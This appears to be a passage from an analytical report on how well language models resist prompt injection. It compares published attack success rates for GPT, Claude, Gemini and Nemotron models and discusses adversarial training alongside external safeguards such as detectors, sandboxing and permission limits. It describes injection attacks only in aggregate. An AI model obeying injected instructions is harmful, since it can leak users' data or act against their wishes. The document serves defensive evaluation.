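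OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of that model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI also says that the model's normal abilities did not suffer and that it didn't become robust by refusing legitimate requests.

A test from outside OpenAI found a smaller gain. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures that Anthropic published for injections hidden in outside content. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and the two companies' tests differ in the kind of injection and the number of attempts. Still, the gap between the results is what one would expect if much of the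 gain were specific to attacks like those in training, as with Howe and colleagues' classifiers.

Google says training with adversarial data significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance to prompt injections. It also uses separate models to detect malicious instructions, and safeguards in the surrounding system. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists further protections outside the weights: running the agent in an isolated environment, giving it only the permissions it needs, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and checking inputs and outputs. Microsoft marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

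Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent with and without such protections. The first four rows come from Anthropic's post, and the last comes from the newer test that VentureBeat describes.

| Model | Model alone | With earlier safeguards | With newer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
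| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer test | 31.5% | – | 0.5% |

The newer test appears to be harder, so Opus 4.8 is not necessarily easier to attack than Opus 4.5. Within each row, most of the reduction in attack success rate comes from protections around the model, which leave the weights unchanged. A low attack success rate for a deployed product is therefore weak evidence about how its weights were trained.

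The same caution applies to the next model, Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the model's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that its evaluations include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. Zero failures in 129 is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% on similar scenarios, and new kinds of injection may succeed more often.

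### What these reports can show about necessity

To measure what adversarial training adds to a commercial model, a developer would have to train the model twice, with and without the attacks, and test both versions the same way. Developers rarely publish such a comparison. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.5 in more than its adversarial training, so the change in failures between them doesn't show the effect of that training alone.

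*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that adversarial training combined with a simple written warning to the model worked better than either alone. This suggests that the training adds protection that the warning doesn't, but it might add less alongside a stronger external defence.

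Independent tests don't rely on attacks chosen by the models' developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that Gray Swan published in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, injections succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. So modern language models aren't automatically robust. But the two models differ in many ways, and the scores don't show how much of the gap is due to adversarial training.

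Claim C, that the highest measured robustness requires adversarial training, therefore remains untested for language models. OpenAI and Google use adversarial training, which is consistent with the claim, but they may use it because it helps, even if another method could do as well.

The protections outside the weights bear more directly on claims A and B. If a detector trained on known injections made an otherwise fragile model robust, it would be a counterexample to claim A, that the model's weights must be fitted to adversarial examples. It would not count against claim B, because the detector itself was fitted to adversarial examples. Limits on permissions need no adversarial examples. An agent that has no way to send email can't leak a document by email, whatever it reads. That guarantee covers only the blocked action, and the limit also stops the agent from sending email when the user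 wants it to.
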